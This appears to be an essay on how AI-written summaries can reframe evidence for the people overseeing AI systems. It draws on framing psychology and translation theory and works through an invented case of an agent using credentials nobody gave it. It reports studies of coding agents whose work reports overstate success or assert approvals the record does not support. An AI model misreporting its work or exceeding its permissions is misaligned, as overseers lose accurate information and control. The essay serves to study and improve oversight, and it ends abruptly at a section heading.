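# Frame preservation in AI-written summaries for human overseers

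## Oversight by summary, and what a frame is

Frame preservation is the requirement that a summary keep the question, comparisons and attitude of the material it condenses, as well as the facts. It has become a practical concern in AI oversight because the people who must judge an AI system now often read an AI-written summary of its work instead of the work itself. A summary can be accurate in every statement and still lead the reader to answer the wrong question.

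There is little direct evidence on how this affects people who oversee AI. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who supervise software agents, describes the literature as mostly high-level argument and controlled experiments on artificial checking tasks. Research on oversight in real settings is only beginning. Much of what we know about frames therefore comes from neighbouring fields, especially the study of news.

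### From scalable oversight to summaries

Scalable oversight is the wider problem of supervising AI whose work people cannot fully check unaided. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) presented it as a shortage of time. Developers might want an agent to do work that would please a user who spent a few hours examining it, but nobody can spend those hours on every training example. So developers use signals that are quicker to check, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor, and these track the real aim imperfectly. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, focused instead on a gap in skill, because the system may be better than its supervisors at most of what the task requires.

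Summaries mainly address the shortage of time. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes a hypothetical AI that learns to write fantasy novels. To reward it properly, a person would have to read every novel in full, so the paper proposes training other agents on narrower tasks to help with the evaluation.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried this on real books in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. A program cut each book into about 200 passages of some 600 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). A version of GPT-3 summarised each passage, then summarised those summaries in batches of ten to thirteen, and repeated the process until one summary of the whole book remained. The team trained the model on summaries that people wrote and on their choices of the better of two summaries. Labellers took more than 12 hours on average to read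 a full book and another hour to summarise it, over fifty times as long as a single step of the recursive procedure. In *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), OpenAI explained that it wanted people's ability to evaluate models to grow as the models' abilities grow.

Labellers judged each summary only against the text it summarised, which above the lowest level consisted of other AI summaries rather than the book itself. Wu and colleagues thought that access to the original might have helped with the build-up of errors, but their models could take in little text at once and the change would have complicated the work. When people who had read the books rated the results, the best model scored 6 out of 7 on just over 5% of its summaries, and its average was well below that of human writers. Whole-book ratings were also lower than the ratings for any single step, because mistakes from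 every level ended up in the final summary.

Two of the failures they discuss bear on frames. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand, meaning for a dance. The model, which saw only that passage, wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage, an ordinary factual error. The other failure is hypothetical. A resentment that builds through small details, each too minor for its chapter summary, could be missing from the final summary even though it is a main theme of the book. Every summary could be accurate, and the reader of the last one would still get a different story.

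Relying on imperfect help can still be reasonable. Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes to answer questions about stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read, so they had to get information from an unreliable AI assistant. On this task and a set of exam questions, people with the assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. However, the results cover only four people per task, and participants could question the assistant, which people who receive a finished summary usually can't do.

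By 2026, AI systems were producing so much work that overseers routinely relied on summaries of it. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation of an AI agent's research ability that generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them in work the main agent had delegated to sub-agents. Reviewers' time cannot grow as fast as this output. Yet Pilditch and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, also warn that model-written analysis may end up "replacing unread transcripts with unverifiable claims".

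Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found no documented case of a leading AI lab using the formal protocols of scalable oversight in production. But they quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who depends on AI review informally, seeing "no choice but to ask another astra" (the company's own model) to read what the first one produced. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe an Anthropic system that condenses interactions of up to hundreds of thousands of tokens to a few hundred before human review. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), cheap AI judges can cover vastly more material, but they are less accurate than expensive oversight and typically weaker than the systems they judge.

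Often the agent under review writes the account itself. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the final reports from thousands of real coding sessions with logs of what the agents had done, and found that the reports referred to about one action in eleven. A low share is not in itself a fault, since a report that listed every file the agent opened would be useless, but it means that whoever writes the report makes many choices on the reader's behalf.

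### Frame, stance and reference point

The *overseer* is the person who must reach a verdict on an AI system or its work. The *oversight question* is what that verdict must settle, such as whether to release a model or accept a repair. The *source* is all the evidence a summary is made from, such as logs, test results and reviewers' notes. The *summariser* is the AI model that writes the summary, whether or not it also did the work.

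The idea of a frame comes from the social sciences. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, gave a definition that researchers on political communication still use. To frame is to select some aspects of a situation and make them more salient (more noticeable, meaningful or memorable) in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, explanation of its cause, moral judgement or remedy. A frame need not do all four. Frames also work by leaving things out, which Entman illustrates with an experiment in which people's choice between two programmes to fight a disease depended on whether the outcomes were described as lives saved or deaths.

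Two of Entman's remarks about journalism apply well to AI oversight, though nobody has tested them there. He writes that reporters can follow every rule of objectivity and still give readers a one-sided framing, and that they can include scattered opposing facts without challenging the dominant frame. If the headline and first four paragraphs present a matter as a success, one unfavorable figure in the fifth does little to change what most readers take away. Entman also cautions that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone, because readers bring their own ideas.

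For oversight, it is more useful to define a *frame* narrowly, as the question, comparison, wording and emphasis through which a text presents its facts. One part of a frame is the *reference point*, the standard against which a text presents a figure, such as a safety limit, a competitor's score or last year's result. Another is the *stance*, the attitude a text expresses towards what it reports, including approval, doubt and degree of certainty. *Reframing* is a change of frame between source and summary that involves no false statement.

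Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, give an example from AI-written news summaries. The human-written summary of a BBC article reported that, according to a study, shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. The AI version described the country as "hit by a growing scandal" over meat products. Both can fit the same facts, but the AI version adds a judgement about how much those facts matter. Pastorino and Moosavi argue that the usual measures of summary quality, which cover factual accuracy, coherence and coverage, largely fail to detect this kind of shift.

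Their benchmark labels a summary as framed when it presents the article through an identifiable interpretive lens. That label depends only on the summary, but an overseer needs to know whether the summary preserves the source's frame. If a safety reviewer wrote an alarmed report, a neutral summary changes the stance, while an alarmed one is faithful, so detecting reframing requires looking at the source.

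### An invented example: the database agent

The following case and its figures are fictional. The oversight question is whether a company should give its AI agent write access to its production database, the live database its business runs on. Write access would let the agent alter or delete records.

The source contains the results of 400 tests. In 12 of them (3%), the agent used credentials that nobody had given it. It breached its permissions in no other way. The agent's predecessor had used such credentials in 20 of 400 tests (5%). The company's safety limit is 1%. A reviewer of the results wrote that access should wait until somebody has explained the 12 cases.

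The overseer receives this summary:

> The agent stayed within its permissions in 97% of tests, up from 95%; reviewers suggested follow-up on some cases.

The summary's opening words, "The agent stayed within its permissions in 97% of tests", are correct, since 388 of 400 is 97%. But they replace the source's breach count with a compliance rate, which makes the problem look smaller. A breach rate of 3% is three times the limit of 1%, while the same shortfall expressed as 97% compliance against a required 99% looks like a near miss. The wording also leaves out the kind of breach. Someone about to give the agent access to a database would be particularly worried to learn that it picks up credentials nobody gave it.

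The next phrase, "up from 95%", is also correct, but the summariser has replaced the safety limit with the predecessor as the reference point. The comparison helps the overseer judge whether the agent has improved, which nobody asked, rather than whether it is safe enough for write access.

The summariser also kept the comparison with the weaker evidence. If both agents had the same true breach rate, a gap at least as wide as 12 versus 20 breaches would occur by chance about 15% of the time. If the agent's true breach rate were at the 1% limit, 400 tests would produce 12 or more breaches less than 0.1% of the time. The source therefore gives weak evidence of an improvement and very strong evidence that the agent violates the limit, but the overseer learns only about the improvement.

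The last clause, "reviewers suggested follow-up on some cases", changes the stance. The reviewer set a condition: no access until there is an explanation. A suggestion of follow-up is something a busy manager can accept while granting access the same afternoon. "Some cases" is true of the twelve, and it is also true of all the breaches there were, though most readers will take it to mean a few of them. (The plural "reviewers" is loose, as only one person wrote the note. "The review suggested follow-up" would cure that and leave the rest of the damage in place.)

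An overseer who reads only this sentence has good reason to say yes, but one who reads the source has good reason to say not yet. It would take an experiment to show whether real overseers would split that way, and Entman's caution applies.

### Where reframing meets error and omission

By contrast, if the same summary had put compliance at 99% or stated that the reviewer approved access, it would have contained a factual error that anyone with the source could identify. Such errors are common in agents' reports on their own work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports against the records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In a separate set of claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported, 69.3% overstated the success of the task.

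False statements about permission seem to be rarer. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) studied the summaries that AI agents write for their next instance when their memory fills up. Authorisations that the record did not support appeared in 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of another's. They can still do harm. When Chu neutralised the false approvals in one set of runs, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120, though this analysis was not planned in advance. The readers in the study were AI agents, so it does not show how a human overseer would react.

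A plain omission leaves out a fact but keeps the rest of the frame. Suppose the summary had read "The agent used credentials it lacked permission to use in 3% of tests, against a limit of 1%". This omits the predecessor and the reviewer's note, and the note is a real loss. But the overseer is still considering the right question and judging the result by the right standard.

In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much goes missing this way. They put 4,799 questions about 37 coding tasks to AI models that stood in for human supervisors. The models scored 92.7% when given the full record and 52.0% when given only the agents' reports.

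The line between omission and reframing is blurred, and the same study suggests why. Two people examined a sample of the facts that report readers had failed to recover. The largest group, 55% to 59% by weighted estimate, were facts that the report mentioned without enough detail to answer the question. Adding a bare mention to a report made no detectable difference, but adding the supporting evidence raised recovery by about 19 points over the mention alone. "Follow-up on some cases" is a bare mention of this kind, even though it would count as covered on a checklist of topics.

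A proposed rule for telling when an omission becomes a reframing is to look at what the summary still contains. Without the 1% limit or any other comparison, the overseer would see only the 3% figure and might well ask what level is acceptable. But the summary still gives the predecessor's figure, so the overseer has no reason to ask, and the omission becomes a reframing.

The line between framing and factual error is also blurred, mostly when it comes to certainty. Yang and colleagues count a claim as unfaithful if the records contradict it or if its scope or certainty goes beyond what they establish. An agent that turns "probably fixed" into "fixed" has therefore both changed the stance and made an unsupported claim. The database summary makes the opposite error by claiming less than the reviewer did. A source nearly always supports a weaker version of its own claim, so a checker who asks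 only whether the source supports each statement in the summary will find nothing to correct.

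## How much wording moves human judgement

Whether the database summary would change an overseer's mind depends on how strongly people respond to wording. Psychologists have measured this since the 1970s, mostly in students and the public and sometimes in doctors. Their classic experiments show which changes of wording matter and roughly how much, though they did not involve overseers of AI.

### Lives saved and lives lost

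*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports the experiment that Entman used as an illustration. Students read about a disease likely to kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that under the first programme "200 people will be saved", while the second offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, so that under the first "400 people will die", while the second offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In the first group, 72% chose the programme with the certain outcome, compared with 22% in the second.

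Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory. People value an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and each further life saved or lost counts for a little less than the one before. In a later version of the theory, which Kühberger (2023) sets out in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, a gain of *x* is worth *x* to the power 0.88. A third of the value of saving 600 people then comes to about 88% of the value of saving 200, so the certain programme looks better. For deaths the curve works the other way. Two-thirds of the pain of losing 600 people is about 95% of the pain of losing 400, so the gamble looks better. (This ignores the theory's separate adjustment for how people weigh probabilities.)

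The theory also holds that losses weigh more than gains of the same size, and Kühberger cites a meta-analysis of over 600 estimates that puts the ratio at about two. The database agent's breach rate of 3% is two points better than its predecessor's 5% and two points worse than the 1% limit. Nobody has tested whether the theory holds for breach rates, but if it does, comparing the agent's rate with the limit should disappoint one overseer about twice as much as comparing it with the predecessor's rate pleases another.

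The famous 50-percentage-point gap is larger than most later ones. In a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies modelled on the disease problem, 63% of people chose the certain gain and 41% chose the certain loss, a gap of 22 points. A more recent study that varied the stakes, probabilities and layout found an average gap of about 26 points.

Researchers usually express such effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis, which covered many kinds of framing task and about 30,000 participants, found an effect of 0.31. A 2018 update that corrected for selective publication found 0.52. The Many Labs project, which pooled the results of every participating laboratory, whatever they showed, found 0.60 for the disease problem, and a survey of over 100,000 people in 49 countries found an effect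 of about the same size.

Having seen the problem before does not seem to reduce the effect of wording. In *Online panels in social science research*, about a quarter of the workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk said they already knew the problem, and the effect was no smaller among people who had seen it before.

### One figure described two ways

The disease problem is one kind of framing task, but another kind is more like a summary. *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, 1998) distinguishes three kinds of framing. *Risky choice framing* describes a sure option and a gamble as gains or as losses, as in the disease problem. *Attribute framing* describes one feature of something positively or negatively, such as calling beef 75% lean or 25% fat. *Goal framing* presents the benefits of doing something or the costs of not doing it. For example, overseers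 might be told that reading the logs will reveal breaches, or that skipping them will let breaches through.

An overseer reading a report on a single agent is mostly exposed to attribute framing. The summary's "97% of tests" and the source's 3% are a standard example. Studies do find an effect for this kind of framing, but the evidence is thinner. Piñon and Gambara's *A meta-analytic review of framming effect* pooled 51 studies with nearly 13,500 participants and estimated *d* at 0.26 for attribute framing, against 0.44 for risky choice. A later meta-analysis on food, described by Kühberger, put the overall effect of positive wording at 0.47, but that average combines 0.82 for people's attitudes to a food with 0.05 for their intentions.

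If half of a group of overseers would approve an agent described by its failures, and their opinions of it follow a bell curve, then with an effect of 0.26, describing it by its successes would raise approval to about 60%. An effect of 0.47 would raise it to 68%, and an effect of 0.05 to only 52%. The food studies therefore leave open whether favourable wording makes overseers approve more agents or just think better of them.

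One set of experiments suggests that wording can change decisions a great deal when the figure describes the quality of evidence. In *Replication Rate, Framing, and Format Affect Attitudes and Decisions about Science Claims*, people chose between two fictional drugs after reading a replication rate, the share of attempts to repeat a study that succeed. At a rate of 92%, one of the drugs attracted 93% of those who read the positive wording and 42% of those who read the negative wording. Each group had only about 50 people, and at a replication rate of 8% the difference was not significant. Counts did no better than percentages at preventing the shift, since with "4 of 10" the drug's share still fell from 82% to 36%. Replacing "97%" with "388 of 400" may therefore not help an overseer much if the summary still counts only successes.

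Meta-analyses of goal framing disagree. Piñon and Gambara estimated the effect at 0.44, but larger reviews of persuasive messages found about 0.10, and Kühberger doubts that a consistent effect exists. Relying on a sternly worded warning to make overseers read more carefully would be unwise.

### Emphasis and the wording of questions

All of these use *equivalency framing*, in which two descriptions state the same fact. Summaries probably reframe more often through *emphasis framing*, which stresses different facts about the same matter. A summariser might turn 3% into 97%, but it has to leave out almost everything in the source. The summariser that kept the predecessor's breach rate and dropped the safety limit changed the emphasis.

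Emphasis framing has been studied more than equivalency framing, but the results are harder to interpret. Kühberger cites a count of 380 framing papers published between 1997 and 2007, of which about 60% used emphasis framing and 20% equivalency framing. If 97% and 3% lead to different verdicts, the information cannot be the reason, because both figures convey the same information. But an overseer who reads about the limit and one who reads about the predecessor have learnt different things, and ought to some extent to reach different conclusions. The experiment cannot separate a proper response to that information from an overreaction to what was presented first or most prominently. Results also depend heavily on which considerations the researcher chose to stress, so an average over many topics is a poor guide to the next one.

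Oversight has one advantage over politics here, because the judgements of people who have read only the summary can be compared with those of people who have read the full source. There is no such benchmark for a newspaper reader's opinion on welfare spending.

The wording of a question can also affect people's judgement. Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students films of traffic accidents. They asked some students how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other, and asked others the same question with a different verb. Average estimates ranged from about 32 miles an hour for "contacted" to about 41 for "smashed into".

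In a second experiment, 150 students watched a film of another accident, which showed no broken glass. A week later, 16 of the 50 who had read "smashed into" remembered broken glass, compared with 7 of the 50 who had read "hit" and 6 of the 50 who had not been asked to estimate the speed. These are small groups, and students recalling a film have less information than an overseer with a document. Still, opening a summary with the question of how far the agent has improved implies that it has.

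### Doctors and short texts

Overseers are usually specialists, so studies of physicians are a better guide than studies of students. Tversky and Kahneman report the same reversal among physicians and university faculty but give no figures for either group.

In *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies* (1982), McNeil, Pauker and colleagues asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery offered a better chance of surviving five years, but 10% of patients died during or soon after the operation, while none died during radiation treatment. Of the physicians who read the figures as survival rates, 84% chose surgery, compared with 50% of those who read them as death rates. The physicians were no less susceptible than the patients. However, they were making a hypothetical choice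 for themselves from a few lines of data, without colleagues or case notes.

The experiment closest to oversight by summary is a randomised trial by Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014), *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results of Randomized Controlled Trials in the Field of Cancer*. It tested abstracts, which many doctors read instead of the full paper. *Spin* here means reporting that emphasises a treatment's benefits although the main result was not statistically significant. The team took 30 abstracts with spin from cancer trials and wrote a second version of each without it. They then gave 300 clinicians one abstract each and asked how beneficial the treatment would be, on a scale from 0 to 10.

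Clinicians who read the spun version rated the treatment 0.71 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). The difference is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, close to Piñon and Gambara's average for attribute framing. The interval is wide, so the true effect could be trivial or nearly twice as large.

More troublingly, the trial also found that readers of the spun abstracts rated the studies as less rigorous, even though as a group they thought better of the treatment. Doubts about the quality of a summary may not stop an overseer from absorbing its conclusion. But the same readers were also more interested in seeing the full article, which would be the best possible reaction from an overseer who had time to read it.

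### When readers are right to respond

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, argue that readers often aren't making a mistake when their judgement shifts between equivalent descriptions, although much of this research treats the shift as an error. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each follows from the other. They are *information equivalent* only if the listener can learn nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. "Half empty" and "half full" are logically equivalent but not information equivalent, because people tend to call a glass half empty when it used to be full.

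*Framing effects and rationality* describes a dice experiment in which Sher and McKenzie measured how much a listener can infer from a speaker's choice of words. Participants rolled a die six times and reported the outcome. Some had a die with one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. The researchers had secretly weighted the dice so that the rarer colour could come up often. When each colour came up three times, 83% of those whose die had one black side reported the number of black results, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. A rational listener who thought the two dice equally likely, and then hears "black three out of six times", should raise the chance that black was the rare colour from 50% to about 70% (0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36)).

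Speakers' choice of wording also reveals their attitudes. In another experiment by the same researchers, participants read about either an impressive or a hopeless research team, with the same record of successes and failures. They were much more likely to report the successes when the team was impressive. A positive description therefore implies a recommendation, and a manager can reasonably treat it as one.

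All of this depends on a speaker who knows something and lets it affect the wording. If an experienced reviewer writes that an agent "stayed within its permissions in 97% of tests", the overseer may reasonably infer that 97% is good for such an agent. But a summariser that describes every agent by its successes is equally likely to use this wording whether the agent is good or bad, so an overseer who thought the agent was 50% likely to be good should still think so. An overseer who reads the sentence as if a colleague wrote it might go to 70% without any evidence. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, make a similar point about laboratories, where random assignment removes the information that a frame would carry in ordinary conversation.

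It would be worse if the summariser's wording depended on something other than the evidence. If its training rewarded cheerful reports, for example, its wording would reflect that training, and the overseer would mistake the cheerfulness for information about the agent. If the summariser instead keeps the reviewer's wording, the overseer can again draw sound inferences from it, because the reviewer chose the words after seeing the results. Sher and McKenzie's account therefore implies that readers can reasonably respond to wording, and it supports preserving frames.

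*How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a comparison also implies which side is the standard. "Girls are just as good as boys at math" treats boys as the standard. Nearly 600 American adults read a report on equal test scores that made the comparison in this order or the reverse, then said which sex was naturally better at math. Among those who did not cite these sentences as an influence, 77% chose boys when boys were the standard and 35% when girls were. People who did well on a separate test of reading between the lines were more likely to choose the group presented as the standard. The phrase "as reliable as its predecessor" has the same form, so it could mislead attentive overseers more than careless ones.

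Mandel's objection is about how people read the numbers. *Communicating numeric quantities in context* (Mandel, 2015) reports a 2014 experiment in which people faced a version of the disease problem set in a war zone, then explained how they had understood the figure in the certain option. Of these people, 64% took it to mean "at least" that many and 30% took it to mean "exactly" that many. On the "at least" reading, it is sensible to prefer the certain option only when it is described as lives saved, because saving at least 200 people is better than letting at least 400 die. The framing effect appeared only among people who read the figure this way. When the description gave both halves, 200 saved and 400 not saved, the share of "at least" readings fell to 24% and the framing effect disappeared.

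Later evidence suggests this is part of the explanation. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, gave 1,697 American adults versions of the problem with different parts missing. In the standard version, the losing frame raised the share of choices that were gambles from 23.8% to 47.5%. When both halves of every option were spelled out, the losing frame still raised that share from 25.0% to 34.9%. McKenzie and colleagues add that an "at least" reading is implausible for bets with fixed sums of money, which also produce framing effects.

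Even if it is natural to read "97%" as "97% or better", an overseer who reads a summary that way has formed a false belief from a true sentence. The summariser had the exact counts and could have been clearer. Giving both the number of tests with a breach and the number without would remove most of the ambiguity. If DeKay's result carries over, it would also remove more than half, but not all, of the framing effect.

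McKenzie and colleagues' third defence is that people often have no settled preference for a frame to distort. Someone torn between two jobs makes no mistake by taking whichever sounds better that day. Some oversight decisions are like this, such as choosing between two agents with different minor faults. But a company that has set a limit of 1% already has a settled preference, and a frame that leads its overseer to accept 3% goes against it.

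### What weakens a frame

Frames do not work on everyone or from every source. Druckman (2001), in *On the Limits of Framing Effects*, presented government aid to the poor as a matter of either humanitarianism or public spending, and attributed the argument to either Colin Powell or the talk-show host Jerry Springer. The frame moved opinions when it came from Powell but not when it came from Springer. Whether overseers treat an AI summariser more like Powell or more like Springer is unknown, and probably depends on how often they have caught its mistakes.

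Framing has less effect when people hear opposing frames. Most framing experiments show each person one side, but in public debate people usually hear both. In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, Sniderman and Theriault (2004) gave survey respondents opposing frames, such as free speech and public safety in a question about a rally by an extremist group. The respondents' answers then matched their existing values more closely. An overseer with a single summary is in the one-sided condition, where framing is strongest, and one possible remedy is to commission a second summary with the opposing frame. But while people can rely on their values when forming political opinions, an overseer who has never heard of the 12 credential breaches can't correct for their omission unless the second summary mentions them.

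The order in which people think through a decision also affects what they choose. According to query theory, people decide by asking themselves a series of questions, and a frame works partly by determining which question comes first. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025) reports that changing this order reduced the frame's effect on choices from a *d* of 0.92 to 0.39. An overseer could easily try this by listing the reasons to refuse access before the reasons to grant it.

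Awareness protects people less consistently. In the study by Holmes and colleagues, people who identified the comparison sentences as an influence showed a smaller effect, but in a second experiment this held only where there was a stereotype to resist, and not for groups such as Montanans and Wyomingites. Explaining the principle may not help either. When McKenzie and colleagues asked whether a patient should let a doctor's choice between "80% cured" and "20% remain sick" influence her, just over half of participants said that doing so would be in her interest. Arguments for and against made no significant difference.

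A company also can't solve the problem by hiring a certain type of person. Kühberger finds no consistent link between thinking style and susceptibility to framing, and he finds that skill with numbers has little effect. Direct experience looks more promising. In a study he cites, a label had less effect, or none, once people could try the product. For an overseer, the nearest equivalent would be reading a few raw test logs, though nobody has tested whether that works.

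### From doctors to overseers of AI

These effects would probably run in the same direction for people trained to oversee AI systems. Physicians responded to survival and death rates much as patients did, and clinicians responded to spin in a kind of text they read for work.

The size of the effect on overseers is much less certain. The disease problem has the largest and best-established effect, but choosing between a sure thing and a gamble has little in common with deciding whether to grant write access. Attribute framing and spin are closer to the overseer's situation, and both suggest that favourable wording shifts judgements by around a quarter of a standard deviation. That would rarely change the verdict on an agent with an obviously terrible record, but it could decide a borderline case. Unlike participants in the experiments, overseers may have to justify a verdict to colleagues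 and can open the source when something looks odd. Both should reduce the influence of wording, though heavy workloads would increase it. Overseers who see many summaries from the same summariser can also compare some of them with the sources and learn its habits, which would make its choice of words informative again.

The psychology also suggests that some losses are easier to repair than others. An overseer who sees 97% can work out the other 3%, and one who knows the company's limit can supply the missing comparison. But no training would let the overseer deduce from the database summary that the agent had used other people's credentials, or that the reviewer wanted to delay access. Experiments on equivalency framing can't measure the harm from such losses, because both groups receive the same facts.

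## Deciding what a summary must keep

An overseer can't recover from a summary what the summariser left out, so somebody has to decide beforehand what must stay in. Translators face a similar decision, because no translation keeps everything about the original, and they have argued for decades about what should take priority. Nobody seems to have tested their standards on summaries written for overseers of AI. Applying them to oversight is still a proposal, but it yields a usable list of things to keep.

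### Rewording within one language

Jakobson (1959), in *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation*, counted rewording as a kind of translation. This *intralingual translation* interprets words using other words in the same language. A summary of logs and reviewers' notes is mostly rewording of this sort.

Jakobson warned that synonyms are rarely complete equivalents: "every celibate is a bachelor, but not every bachelor is a celibate." The database summary has the same problem, because using unauthorised credentials is only one kind of permissions breach, and other kinds don't involve credentials.

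Staying within one language also makes mistakes harder to notice. Nida (1964) observed in *Principles of Correspondence* that translations between closely related languages are often quite poor, because superficial similarities deceive the translator. French *demander*, for instance, means "ask", not "demand". A summary shares most of its vocabulary with its source, so the risk is at least as great. In an incident log, "resolved" may mean only that someone closed the ticket, but a manager who reads it in a summary will assume someone fixed the fault.

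### Rival standards of equivalence

Nida distinguished two aims in translation. *Formal equivalence* keeps the form and content of the message as close to the original as possible. A formal translation of Paul's letter to the Romans would use "greet one another with a holy kiss", probably with a footnote on how people greeted each other in New Testament times. *Dynamic equivalence* tries to give new readers the same relationship to the text that the first readers had, so J. B. Phillips translated the same phrase as "give one another a hearty handshake all around".

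A formally equivalent summary of the database tests would repeat the breach count and the reviewer's note word for word. Verbatim repetition is practical for two sentences but not for the logs of 400 tests. A dynamically equivalent summary would leave the overseer as reluctant to grant access as someone who had read everything. The database summary probably fails that standard. However, a summary containing only the words "Do not grant access yet" would meet it, even though it gives the overseer no reasons and nothing to check.

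House (2001), in *Translation Quality Assessment*, raised a different objection to Nida, arguing that nobody has found a satisfactory way to measure whether two sets of readers respond equivalently, and that tests of readers' responses largely ignore the source. The measurement problem is less serious in oversight, where the response that matters is a verdict, and verdicts are easy to count. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in financial analysis, criticises research on text compression for neglecting to test whether the decision implied by the source survives. According to the study, researchers judge even methods designed to retain key information mainly by task quality or summary metrics.

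Comparing texts clause by clause requires finer categories. Catford (1965), in *Translation Shifts*, used *shift* for any departure from formal correspondence between source and translation. A *level shift* moves meaning between grammar and vocabulary. For example, Russian has one verb form for doing something and another for doing it to completion, and Herzen contrasts the two in a passage about a man's wasted decade. English has no such pair, so the translator has to use different verbs, asking what the man did and then what he achieved. *Category shifts* stay within grammar and change the structure, word class, unit size or choice within a system such as singular and plural.

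The last clause of the database summary contains several changes of this kind. The reviewer's modal verb in "should wait" became the much weaker ordinary verb "suggested". The clause "until somebody has explained the 12 cases" became the noun "follow-up", and one reviewer became "reviewers".

However, a checker can't learn from a list of shifts which ones matter. Catford reports that in a sample of translated French texts, the definite article corresponded to English "the" only 64.6% of the time, and there is nothing wrong with that. Munday (2016) gives the example of a man who searches through someone's "belongings" in English and through the person's bag in Spanish, which is harmless if the belongings were in a bag. Catford's categories also don't cover the worst fault in the database summary. "Up from 95%" is a good rendering of something in the source, but the summariser had already gone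 wrong by choosing to render the predecessor's result instead of the safety limit.

Purpose can settle that choice. In *Towards a General Theory of Translational Action*, first published in German in 1984, Reiß and Vermeer (2014) set out *skopos theory*, named after the Greek word for purpose. Its main rule is that a translation's purpose determines whether to translate, what to translate and how. For example, a translator should keep all the elaborate wording of a German death notice to show British readers what such notices look like, but write an ordinary British notice to tell them that somebody has died.

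Reiß and Vermeer call a translation *adequate* if its choices consistently suit its purpose. They call it *equivalent* only if it can do the same job in its new setting as the source did in the old one, which makes equivalence a special case of adequacy. In one of their examples, which closely resembles oversight by summary, a publisher orders a short abstract of a foreign novel to decide whether to publish it. The publisher wants a summary adequate to that decision, not an equivalent of the novel.

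By this standard the database summary is inadequate for deciding on write access, because it omits the limit that the decision depends on. Its first half would be adequate for a company newsletter on how the agents are improving.

The weakness of skopos theory is that a bad purpose produces a bad standard. Schäffner's *Skopos theory* explains that fidelity to the source ranks below both the purpose and making sense to the reader, and requires only that some relationship to the source remain. A product team that wanted its launch approved could make approval the purpose, and the misleading summary would then count as excellent. Christiane Nord, who translated Reiß and Vermeer's book into English, adds a duty of loyalty to the author, the audience and the commissioner. That seems right for oversight. The overseer should set the purpose, but the summariser still has a duty to the reviewer not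 to turn a condition into a suggestion.

House's own distinction is based on how visible the original remains. A *covert translation* reads as if it had been written for its new readers, and the translator may change the wording considerably to achieve this. An *overt translation* keeps the original in view, so that readers can judge it "from outside". House considers covert translation more deceptive. The summary "Some cases need follow-up" would be covert, because the overseer couldn't tell whose opinion it was. "The reviewer wrote that access should wait until somebody has explained the 12 cases" would be overt.

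### Equivalent for what?

Some scholars reject the search for equivalence. Mary Snell-Hornby argued that the term suggests a symmetry between languages that hardly exists. Gideon Toury, in a passage that Reiß and Vermeer quote, complained that theories of translation always come with conditions "postulated as the only proper ones", and so cover only part of what translators do. He preferred to start from the texts that a culture accepts as translations and describe how they work there.

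Their criticisms apply even more strongly to summaries. Fifty words can't be symmetrical with the logs of 400 tests, and two overseers with different questions need different summaries of the same logs. But House objects that Toury's approach gives no criteria for judging how good a particular translation is, and a person checking a summary has to make that kind of judgment.

A standard can survive these objections if it is relative to a stated purpose. House quotes the linguist Vladimir Ivir, who held that equivalence is relative and emerges from the situation in which a text is used. Reiß and Vermeer reach a similar position by a different argument. Calling a summary "equivalent to the source" is close to meaningless unless the purpose is stated. Somebody can check the claim that a summary is equivalent for the question of write access, because the two texts then need to agree only on a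 few stated points.

Translation theory is less helpful in choosing those points, because a summariser has to drop nearly all the sentences that a translator could normally carry over. House classes résumés and abstracts as *versions* rather than translations because they have a new purpose. An oversight source also tends to contain several accounts that may conflict, such as those from the agent, the test software and the reviewer, while a translator usually works from one author's text. Fidelity to "the source" therefore doesn't settle whose account the summariser should follow.

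### Where translators change the frame

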